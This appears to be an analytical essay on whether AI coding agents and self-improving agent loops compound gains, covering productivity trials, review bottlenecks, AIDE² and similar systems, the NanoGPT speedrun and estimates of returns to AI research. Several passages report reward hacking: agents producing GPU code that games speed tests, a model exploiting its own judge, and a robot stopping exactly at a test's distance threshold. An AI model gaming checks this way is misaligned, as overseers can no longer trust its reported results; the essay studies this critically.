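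Some tooling stays useful as models improve. On ARC-AGI-3, the adapted setup added more points to GPT-6 Astra than to the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. It added fewer to GPT-6.2 Astra than to GPT-6 Astra, mainly because a score can't exceed 100 per cent. Memory remains useful however capable the model is. So, probably, do a company's private rules, which won't be in a new model's training data, and scripts that give an agent access to a mailbox or a running product. Tooling that makes up for a model's weakness in reasoning or tool use is more likely to lose its value at the next release.

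### How much of the gain comes from new models

Accounts like Lopopolo's can't separate the effect of new models from that of new tooling, but benchmarks that vary both allow a rough comparison. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the gap between the best and worst models across many benchmarks was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. Liu and Han cite another benchmark on which scores differed by up to 16.8 points among twelve models in the same harness, and by up to 4.9 points among five harnesses with the same model. If we add the model gap and the harness gap in each case, the harness gap is about 16 to 23 per cent of the total. These shares are imprecise because chance inflates the gaps, and they compare products available at one time rather than gains from one year to the next.

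ARC-AGI-3 scores allow an estimate of how much the setup contributed to the rise in scores between July and September. GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the adapted setup in September, a rise of 92 points. Changing only the model would have raised the score to 62.7 per cent, which leaves 37 points, or 40 per cent of the rise, for the setup. If we instead change the setup first, using the 25-point gain that OpenAI measured with Sol, the setup's share is 27 per cent. Both shares are approximate, because the 25-point gain comes from a different set of games and the standard setup may have changed between July and September.

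Skills can account for more than that when the new model is only slightly better. In SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 42.1 per cent of tasks without skills in the OpenHands harness, and its successor Opus 4.8 passed 54.1 per cent with them. The skills added 11 points to Opus 4.7 and 8.4 to Opus 4.8, so they account for between 70 and about 90 per cent of the 12-point rise, depending on which model's gain we use. But the gain was smaller on the newer model, and a developer can add the same skills only once, while new models keep coming out.

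The developer also makes only part of this tooling. OpenAI supplied the ARC-AGI-3 settings, and other companies and open-source projects supply most harnesses. In ordinary programming, then, new models probably account for most of the recent gains, and the developer's own instructions and skills account for a fairly small part. Those instructions and skills could help much more in specialised work that depends on procedures the model doesn't know. The experiments provide little evidence about the tests, linters and scripts that a team builds up over many months in one repository, which may also help more.

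To the developer, a better model is an outside input, as the growing number of researchers was for Moore's Law. Holding the model fixed would show how far tooling can go by itself. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, running 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a general-purpose harness, with the same model on 50 bug-fixing tasks. The success rate did not improve significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Fifty tasks can reveal only large changes, and releases with many new features did tend to fix more bugs, at a higher cost. But all the changes that the researchers identified as making the agent worse had passed the project's automatic tests, which checked whether the harness's code worked and did not measure how well the agent did its job.

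## Whether faster coding leads to faster delivery

On the billing program, someone has to decide what to change before the agent writes any code. Once the code passes its tests, someone has to review it, integrate it with colleagues' work and release it to users. The time that tooling saves matters only to the extent that it shortens this whole process.

### Time per task

The best-known test of AI's effect on programming is a randomised trial from METR, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on large, mature open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, averaging two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When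 they could, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Becker and colleagues found that developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Economists who read the study's design predicted a cut of 39 per cent, and machine-learning experts predicted 38 per cent. In screen recordings, developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. The researchers thought the developers' familiarity with their code and the size of the projects contributed to the slowdown, and warned against applying the result to smaller or less familiar projects.

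METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18 per cent for those ten (confidence interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase) and by 4 per cent for the other 47 (from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on task time in either group.

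These estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks. One participant avoided submitting tasks that took 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10 per cent. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52 per cent. If the developer holds back that task, the measured saving is only 10 per cent.

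METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models bring "material acceleration" but that this kind of trial can no longer measure it reliably. Selection may have affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks.

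Surveys give much higher figures. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. One likely reason for the gap is that people take on jobs that AI has made easy, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data, which they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. Even the figures for value may be too high. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

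### Output per developer

Records of what developers produce avoid the problem of self-reports. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) compared 16,223 Microsoft engineers with themselves across weeks. They completed 40.5 per cent more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in weeks without it, for the same amount of coding time. Selection would inflate this figure if engineers use Copilot more in weeks when the work suits it. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

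In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the typical pull request had become larger. The researchers attribute a factor of about 1.5 to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once, so the researchers can't tell how much of it came from AI. They regard the result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones, which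 fits the slowdown in METR's first trial.

If agent tooling compounded strongly, developers' gains should keep growing for as long as they use agents. At this company, the average gain mostly levelled off after the first month. It was 1.32 times after three months, 1.27 after six and 1.41 after nine. The heaviest users gained about threefold in the first month and stayed near that level through the ninth. He and colleagues found that developers produced more as their accumulated use of AI grew, which is consistent with compounding, but this could also be because productive developers accumulate use faster. The company's outside inputs also grew. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

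Better models may explain much of the growth that does occur. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked developers who adopted Claude Code in mid-2025. Their gain declined at first, then held steady, and rose sharply only after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November. They had months to build up instructions and scripts before that release, although nobody recorded how many did. A study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after any model release, but so few developers still worked without AI by then that the study could easily have missed one.

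### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues also measured how much of the extra code reaches users. Their data cover more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and include internal records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers a year earlier and measured the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Effect of autocomplete | Effect of agents working alongside the developer |
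|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Agents tend to write wordy code, which inflates the figures in the first rows, but that can't explain why pull requests rose three times as much as releases. Each release may now contain more changes, which would explain part of the difference. The rest is probably because agents speed up some stages of the work much more than others.

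Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl formulated for programs running on several processors, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25 to 35 per cent of the development cycle. Suppose a new feature takes ten weeks from idea to release: three weeks of coding, four of review and testing, and three of coordination and deciding what to build. If coding becomes ten times faster, it takes 0.3 weeks and the feature takes 7.3, so the whole process is 1.37 times faster. Infinitely fast coding would make it 1.43 times faster. After the first tenfold speed-up, all further improvements in coding can save only another 0.3 weeks in total. A feedback loop that speeds up only coding soon approaches this limit, however strongly its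 gains compound.

The law describes how long one feature takes, but the number of features a team delivers each month depends on its busiest stage. If reviewers already have all the work they can handle, faster coding will lengthen their queue without increasing the number of features delivered, unless the people who save time on coding help with reviewing.

Demirer and colleagues use a less rigid model, in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of human work at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value so far below 1 means that code is of little use without more human work to go with it. With their estimates, if one stage produces A times as much and people put no more work into the next stage, that next stage produces more by a factor of:

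(0.75 · A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

However large A becomes, this factor can't exceed 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. In the table, five stages separate lines of code from releases. Applying the formula five times to an unlimited supply of code gives factors of 1.59, 1.32, 1.20, 1.14 and finally 1.09, so releases would rise by only 9 per cent. The measured effect of autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, is 10 per cent.

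The model is rough. It is fitted to six numbers, and in practice developers can move their time to wherever work piles up. Agents raised releases by 20 per cent, about twice what the model allows for a tool that only writes code, and this mismatch may be the model's most useful result. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help at later stages, and that the bottleneck is moving towards the end of the process as tools improve.

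### More code to check

Code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change (a pull request) before it joins the main program, took 10 to 15 per cent of developers' time, according to research cited in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026). At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by handing review to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. People also reviewed less thoroughly, and the share of pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

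AI-authored changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than the same developer's other changes of similar size. If review and testing took 20 per cent longer in the ten-week example, the feature would take 8.1 weeks with tenfold faster coding, a speedup of 1.23 times instead of 1.37.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar bottleneck across 718 firms, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed revision. Coding became more productive, but output did not rise to match. A November update extended the data to August 2026 and 720,542 engineers, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

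In *The Velocity Paradox*, an engineering manager at Quilt, which makes hardware devices, says Claude wrote a feature in an afternoon that would have taken the manager a week, but the team then needed weeks to test and merge it. Some of Quilt's tests require a person to walk to a bench and press a button. The manager also says that engineers who spend two days writing a change understand it thoroughly by the end. When an agent writes the change, the engineer listed as its author may know little about it, so the reviewer has to work out more alone.

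The evidence on defects is mixed. DORA, a research programme run by Google, which sells AI coding tools, surveys software professionals each year. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), DORA's 2025 results linked AI use to delivering more software, whereas earlier results had linked it to delivering less, but heavier AI users still reported less stable releases. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign that AI-authored changes led to more bug fixes in the following two weeks. Neither measure would detect code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The study cites conflicting evidence on maintainability. In one study, developers rewrote agents' code more often, but a controlled experiment found that code written with AI was no harder for other developers to extend.

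The choice of agent may matter more than whether a person or an agent wrote the code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests for 90 days after they were merged. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the five agents differed more from one another than they did from people.

### Automating the remaining stages

Bottlenecks in review and testing may not last, because agents can take over those stages too. If review and testing also became ten times faster in the ten-week example, the feature would take 3.7 weeks. If coordination and deciding what to build also sped up tenfold, it would take one week.

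| Stages that are ten times faster | Weeks per feature | Speed relative to the start | Speed relative to the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.3 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Coding, review and testing | 3.7 | 2.70 | 1.97 |
| All stages | 1.0 | 10 | 3.70 |

Each tenfold speed-up of a stage increases delivery speed more than the one before, because the remaining stages make up a growing share of the total time. Delivery could therefore accelerate for a while as agents take over one stage after another, even if the agents improve at a steady pace. Slow delivery today is thus weak evidence that it will stay slow. But the acceleration ends once agents have taken over the last stage. Because most of the gain comes at the end, a single stage that is hard to automate can hold back most of it.

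A few teams may already be partway along this path. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* summarises data from CircleCI, which sells tools for testing and releasing software. The average team's throughput rose 59 per cent in a year, but almost all the increase came from the top 5 per cent of teams.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes the boldest position on review, arguing that agents can already find defects, enforce style, pass on knowledge and keep a team informed more cheaply than human reviewers can, and that compulsory human review only creates the next bottleneck. The company that tried to double its output offers some support, since its rate of reversed changes stayed flat while AI took over much of the reviewing. But people there still looked at two-thirds of the changes, and a change that hasn't been reversed can still contain a defect that goes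 unnoticed for months. A reviewing agent can also miss an error because it lacks the same information as the agent that wrote the code, such as the billing program's unwritten rule on rounding tax.

Automatic checks are easier to speed up. Engineers at incident.io, which sells software for handling outages, describe in *DevEx matters for coding agents, too* how agents wrote code in seconds and then waited a minute and a half to learn whether it compiled. The engineers cut the wait to under ten seconds, partly by having Claude Code write a 700-line replacement for a slow code generator. The replacement runs in 0.21 seconds instead of 45.

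In this case, an agent improved the tooling that had been slowing agents down, which the engineers call a "virtuous cycle". They estimate that the new generator has saved about three days of waiting, not counting the effect of interruptions. Each check used to take 90 seconds and now takes ten, so speeding up the checks further can save at most ten seconds each.

Deciding what to build may be the hardest stage to automate, and app store data give some idea of what happens when only the earlier stages speed up. Demirer and colleagues report that new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79 to 86 per cent. Many of the additional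 apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to find and try new ones. Faster review and testing alone would not solve either problem.

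## Agents that rewrite their own tooling

In all the loops described so far, a developer decided which lessons to store, which tools to build or which changes to keep. Researchers have also automated the whole loop. An agent edits its own harness, a benchmark measures whether the edit helped, and the process repeats for hours or days. The underlying model usually stays the same, in which case any gain must come from the tooling.

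Most of these systems follow the same algorithm:

1. Run the agent on a set of benchmark tasks and record its score.
2. Give a language model the agent's code and the results of earlier attempts, and have it propose a change.
3. Run the changed agent on the same tasks.
4. Keep the change if the score beats the best so far, and discard it otherwise.
5. Go back to step 2 with the best version.

For example, the change might shorten the agent's prompts or make it try several approaches to a problem before choosing one. The benchmark serves the same purpose as the billing program's test suite.

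The idea of software that rewrites itself is older than language models. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical "Gödel machine" that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. As Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, such proofs are generally impractical, so working systems test their rewrites instead. The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) of 2023 used a language model to improve other programs, then applied the same procedure to itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 kept an archive of coding agents that rewrote their own code, so it could build on versions other than the current best.

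### AIDE²: seven improvements in eight days

Weco AI makes a research agent called AIDE. Given a program and a measurable goal, such as the accuracy of a model the program trains, AIDE repeatedly edits the program to get a better result. AIDE², a system by Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, applies the same method to AIDE's own code.

The system has two loops. In the inner loop, the agent being improved trains machine-learning models, writes algorithms for hard contest-style programming puzzles, and improves the harnesses of other agents. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the first agent's code and past results and proposes a rewrite. The inner agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent on Claude Opus 4.7 throughout.

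Every version had the same dollar budget per task for model tokens and code execution, so no version could score higher just by spending more. The inner agent saw only a public score, while the outer loop kept or discarded each version based on its results on private data. Using private data affected which versions were kept, since across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best version so far on the public score.

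The main run started from a stripped-down AIDE and lasted eight days. It tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

Most of the kept rewrites are sensible engineering. The starting agent always refined its best solution so far. The final version divides its attempts among five strategies, favours those that have worked well, and regularly tries to improve its best solution with a different strategy. It also puts a short summary in each prompt instead of the full history. By the end of a run, its prompts were 7 to about 50 times shorter than the starting agent's, depending on the benchmark, so the same money could buy more attempts. One new rule, meant to avoid choosing solutions with lucky scores, never changed which solution the agent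 chose when the researchers replayed it on later runs.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested three versions on benchmarks that had not been used to choose the rewrites. The last row shows how often an agent's faster code for graphics chips lost most of its speed-up, or crashed, in a real training program. The researchers count these cases as reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure.

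| Test | Start | Version from step 47 | Version from step 85 | Weco's production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest algorithms) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests, percentile) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research, improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
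| Reward hacking (lower is better) | 55% | 39% | 32% | 39% |

The improvements clearly carried over to new tasks, even to weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection benchmark. The lead over the production agent is less certain, because on FML-Bench it is well within the margin of error, and the weather result comes from one task with three runs per agent.

The gains also shrank. It took six steps to find the first two rewrites that were kept and 79 to find the other five, or about 16 steps per rewrite. By step 47 the agent had made 70 per cent of its eventual gain on ALE-Bench and 96 per cent on FML-Bench. On MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, the version from step 47 did slightly better than the final one.

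Srikanth and colleagues don't report what the eight days cost. For the tests on new benchmarks, they capped each run at $5 on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench and at $15 on WeatherBench 2, so testing one version on all three cost at most $875. The outer loop is expensive because it has to grade every rewrite several times on a whole set of tasks.

The harness also helped other models, though not on every benchmark. With a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash in the final harness scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench, more than the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored in the starting harness (1,796). On MLE-Bench, the final harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's score.

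### How many improvements are luck?

A loop that keeps whichever version scores highest will keep some changes by chance. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate how many in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. If none of 99 proposals makes the agent better or worse, and scores vary randomly from test to test, the first proposal has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of kept changes is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2, and each one raises the highest score without improving the agent.

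Weco's main run kept seven changes, and two more runs of the same procedure kept two and four. The average of 4.3 is almost exactly what chance alone would produce, so the number of successive improvements, the most quoted fact about AIDE², is weak evidence that the loop works. The results on new benchmarks are much stronger evidence, because luck in choosing a version doesn't carry over to tasks that weren't used to choose it. But all the versions in those tests came from the main run.

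Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies in which researchers describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and found that only 22 per cent both ran the full loop at least twice and checked the results outside it.

### Later rounds and unreliable scores

Other systems also make most of their gains early. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe ECG-RSI, which repeatedly improves the training data for a model that reads electrocardiograms. Its average gain on seven outside benchmarks was 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third. Results on three benchmarks got worse in the third round. DataFoundry, which prepares training data, did best after two rounds. One more round lowered its score on finance tasks from 66.1 to 58.3.

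Some of the gain in these loops is also specific to the tasks used for selection. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a recent successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, raised its success rate on the tasks it evolved on from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent, a gain of 42.4 points. The same harness gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks of new programming tasks.

How well a feedback loop works depends heavily on how reliably its results can be checked. The survey by Chen, Wang and Qu covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, including work on agents that correct their own answers, models that train on their own output and systems that automate research. Self-training works when answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades when they can't. Models that grade their own work learn to exploit the grader, and automated research systems produce fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit.

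Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study in which a model trained against its own judge. During training, the share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72 to 94 per cent, but the share that were correct stayed at 20 per cent. Judges built on other models accepted many of the same wrong answers.

Automatic checks can also be wrong. In a robotics experiment, a loop accepted new skills only after they passed several tests, yet the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. One test checked whether the robot had come within a certain distance of an object, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance. The researchers had to repair the harness about twice for every skill the loop accepted, so people still did much of the work.

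Even with a sound benchmark, an agent's improvement slows or stalls once it has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish, according to University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). The article describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system that improves its evaluators along with its agents. To keep the evaluators from becoming lenient, the system checks each new one against a fixed reference, such as human labels. Even so, an agent that it evolved to write mathematical proofs beat a human-built one only when the system's own grader was on the panel. Without that grader, the scores were about equal, at 4.03 and 4.08.

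### Is the improved agent a better improver?

In the main AIDE² run, Weco's production agent proposed every rewrite. The inner agent got better at research, but it never used that ability to find the next rewrite. The run therefore shows that an agent can improve another agent's tooling, but not that the improvement speeds up further improvement.

Comparing gains from one round to the next can't show whether the improver is getting better, because the agent it works on changes too. Suppose an improver adds 10 points to a weak agent, and its successor then adds 4 points to the resulting stronger agent. The successor may be worse, or it may be better but have had less left to improve. Gains can also grow without a better improver if the loop reaches a stage where improvements are easy to find.

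A swap test settles whether the loop has improved its own ability to improve. Researchers make two identical copies of an agent and have the old improver work on one and the new improver on the other, with the same budget. They then compare the two resulting agents on tasks that neither improver used. If the new improver's agent does better, the loop has improved that ability.

Of the 90 studies, 26 claim to have produced a better improver. An independent coder found that 23 of them make some relevant comparison, and that 22 of those comparisons favour the new system. But only four studies ran the swap test with identical starting points and matched budgets. Srikanth and colleagues also ran such a test, although they don't claim a better improver.

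| System | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The original and self-improved improvers | The new one was better with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral |
| MetaRSI | The original and updated improvers, each working on a copy of one released system | The new one added 7.2 points, the old one 4.9 |
| Sivia | The initial and learned procedures for updating a skill | The new one was better |
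| MASS | Two generations of a model, each designing workflows for the same tasks | The new one was better |
| AIDE² | The step-47 agent and Weco's production agent, each improving the step-47 agent | Final scores of 0.780 and 0.782, inconclusive |

In the AIDE² test, each improver had three runs of 50 steps. The step-47 agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, which would be a large advantage if it held up in more runs. The final scores may be a poor measure of either improver. They are within 0.004 of each other and of the main run's 0.778, so all the runs may have been approaching the highest score this benchmark allows. Srikanth and colleagues say that a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive. Weco said in an earlier report, quoted in Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), that it did not believe the system was near an intelligence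 explosion.

At least some of the positive results are probably real, but they are few and vary in quality. In MASS, one model acts as agent, evaluator and optimiser, and the system made no progress on two benchmarks that run tests on the output. The STOP result suggests that a loop may need a sufficiently capable model to improve its own improver at all.

The clearest measurement comes from *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which describes a system that can change its training data, model or harness, and can also revise how it decides among these changes. With the same budget, the revised version gained about 1.47 times as much as the original. In the earlier example of a developer whose tools each saved 30 per cent less than the last, the search for tools had to become about 1.43 times as productive with every new tool to keep the savings from shrinking. MetaRSI's factor is slightly higher, but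 the system revises its decision process only after a series of ordinary improvements, and a single comparison can't show whether the next revision would help as much.

To show that gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over several generations. The closest attempt is RSIFlow, which applied each improver from five successive rounds to the same initial agent. Later improvers did better, but RSIFlow doesn't report whether the budgets were equal.

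### The NanoGPT speedrun

All these loops are new, and most run for only a few rounds. The NanoGPT speedrun provides a much longer record of people, and more recently agents, repeatedly improving one thing. It is a public contest to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The contest shows how returns change as the easy ideas run out, but it doesn't test feedback, because contestants improve a training program instead of their own tooling.

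In 2024, training in the NanoGPT speedrun took 45 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025, and that the record then stayed near 3 minutes until July. Over the next three months it fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. By March 2026 there had been 77 records, according to 4o4-ai, and the time was about 87 seconds, based on the 31-fold total speed-up given by METR (2026).

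Training speed doubled almost four times in roughly the first eight months, but only about once in the next fourteen. Returns fell steeply but not steadily. Contestants halved the record time in the nine months after June 2025, when it might have seemed to have reached its limit.

Agents have so far played a small part in the main contest. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 19 improvements that people had already made. The agents started from the previous record's code and in some cases received hints. METR found that four official records from between late 2025 and early 2026 credited an agent alongside a person, and it judged the agents' contributions relatively shallow.

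Agents have done more in a separate contest that allows changes only to the optimiser (the part of the program that adjusts the model during training) and a few related settings. The aim is to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes how the company let Codex and Claude Code work on this for two weeks. The agents did about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours of chip time. Claude Code's best result was 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the best human result of 2,990.

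Prime Intellect later ran 18 models on the same kind of task and reported the results in *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The best model, Claude Fable 5, went from a baseline of 3,290 steps to 2,726, compared with the human record of 2,600. It saved 280 steps in the first 24 hours and 284 over the following week or so, about 37 a day. These agents also run into diminishing returns, even though they work without a break and can run far more experiments than a person.

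A fixed target makes returns look worse than they are in research as a whole. If no program could train this model in less than a minute on these chips, the record could improve from 87 seconds by a factor of only 1.45, however good the researchers became. The contest also doesn't reward ideas that help only larger models or that improve performance on tasks other than predicting text. When progress on one problem slows, AI companies can move to a new one where easy improvements are still available. METR found a similar shift even within the speedrun, where early records came mostly from changes to the model's architecture, middle ones from its attention mechanism and from running work in parallel, and later ones increasingly from the optimiser and low-level chip code. AIDE² also had a fixed target, so its slowdown may partly reflect its benchmark.

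It is also unclear how much effort went into each record, and returns should be measured against effort. In a July 2026 proposal for comparing people and agents by cost, METR estimated that a further 1 per cent improvement would take very roughly $2,500 of human labour. Halving the time again would take 69 such improvements, or about $170,000 if the price stayed the same. METR proposes finding the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents, and calls this an agent's "expenditure horizon".

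In one respect, the speedrun makes progress look easier than it would be in a closed loop, which has no outside inputs. METR found that imported ideas had made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and newly invented ones 1.6 times. Measured in doublings, invention accounts for only about 14 per cent of the progress. Contestants got most of the rest from research that other people had already done, and a closed loop would have to do that research itself.

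## Estimates of the returns to research effort

Training in the NanoGPT speedrun became about 31 times faster, which is almost five doublings, but nobody recorded the contestants' total effort. If that effort doubled four times, r was about 1.2; if five times, about 1; and if six times, about 0.8. Researchers have rough records of both progress and effort for AI software as a whole, and several have used them to estimate r.

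### Dividing one growth rate by another

When efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, there is no need to count doublings. In Jones's law, efficiency can grow steadily only if the growth of research input exactly makes up for ideas getting harder to find. If g_A is the growth rate of efficiency and g_R that of research input, this means that β · g_A = λ · g_R. Rearranging gives:

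r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year (about 2.5-fold) and research input by 0.86 log points (about 2.4-fold). The ratio of these rates, r, is about 1.07. At that value, doubling all the research ever done makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the twofold gain that the loop needs.

The 0.86 comes from staff numbers since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 log points a year, and headcount at AI laboratories overall grew by about 0.88. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four measurements that differ widely.

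| Measure of efficiency | Weight | Growth (log points a year) | r, if staff is the only input (0.86) | r, if experiment compute also counts (1.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to run a model at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 1/2 | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level | 1/6 | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 1/6 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
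| Language-model improvements that help equally at any scale | 1/6 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Weighted average | | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.80 |

Tadepalli gives the first measure the most weight because the compute needed to run a model determines how many automated researchers can run on a fixed stock of chips. But that measure relies on the prices of a small set of open-weight models between April 2024 and November 2025, while the other three cover about a decade from 2012.

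The last measure comes from a study that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help mainly in large training runs contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed only about 2.6-fold over the eleven years. If only that remainder counts, r is about 0.1, which is far too low for the loop to sustain itself.

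Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges and found a 95 per cent interval for r of 0.45 to 2.52. In 56 per cent of the simulations, r exceeded 1. Efficiency growth was by far the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of that uncertainty, compared with 11 per cent for growth in research input.

### The published values

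Computer chess has the best data. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, in work summarised by Epoch AI. Each Stockfish update comes with an estimate of how many Elo points it adds. The researchers converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have improved play by the same amount. They measured research input by the number of tests run on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the error is normally distributed, the chance that r is above 1 is about 13 per cent.

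Erdil and colleagues had much less data on computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. For each, they had only an average rate of progress over several years, which they compared with growth in the number of people publishing relevant papers. They started from a deliberately vague prior estimate of r and updated it on this single data point. All four central estimates were above 1, but none significantly. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result.

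*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) builds on these estimates and adds one for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm in a survey became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson advise taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt". Their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4, partly because they think the narrower estimates leave out some kinds of progress.

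Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates also includes two later studies. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) estimated the returns at 1.2 using computer vision. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) applied the publication-counting method to three fields of AI, including language models.

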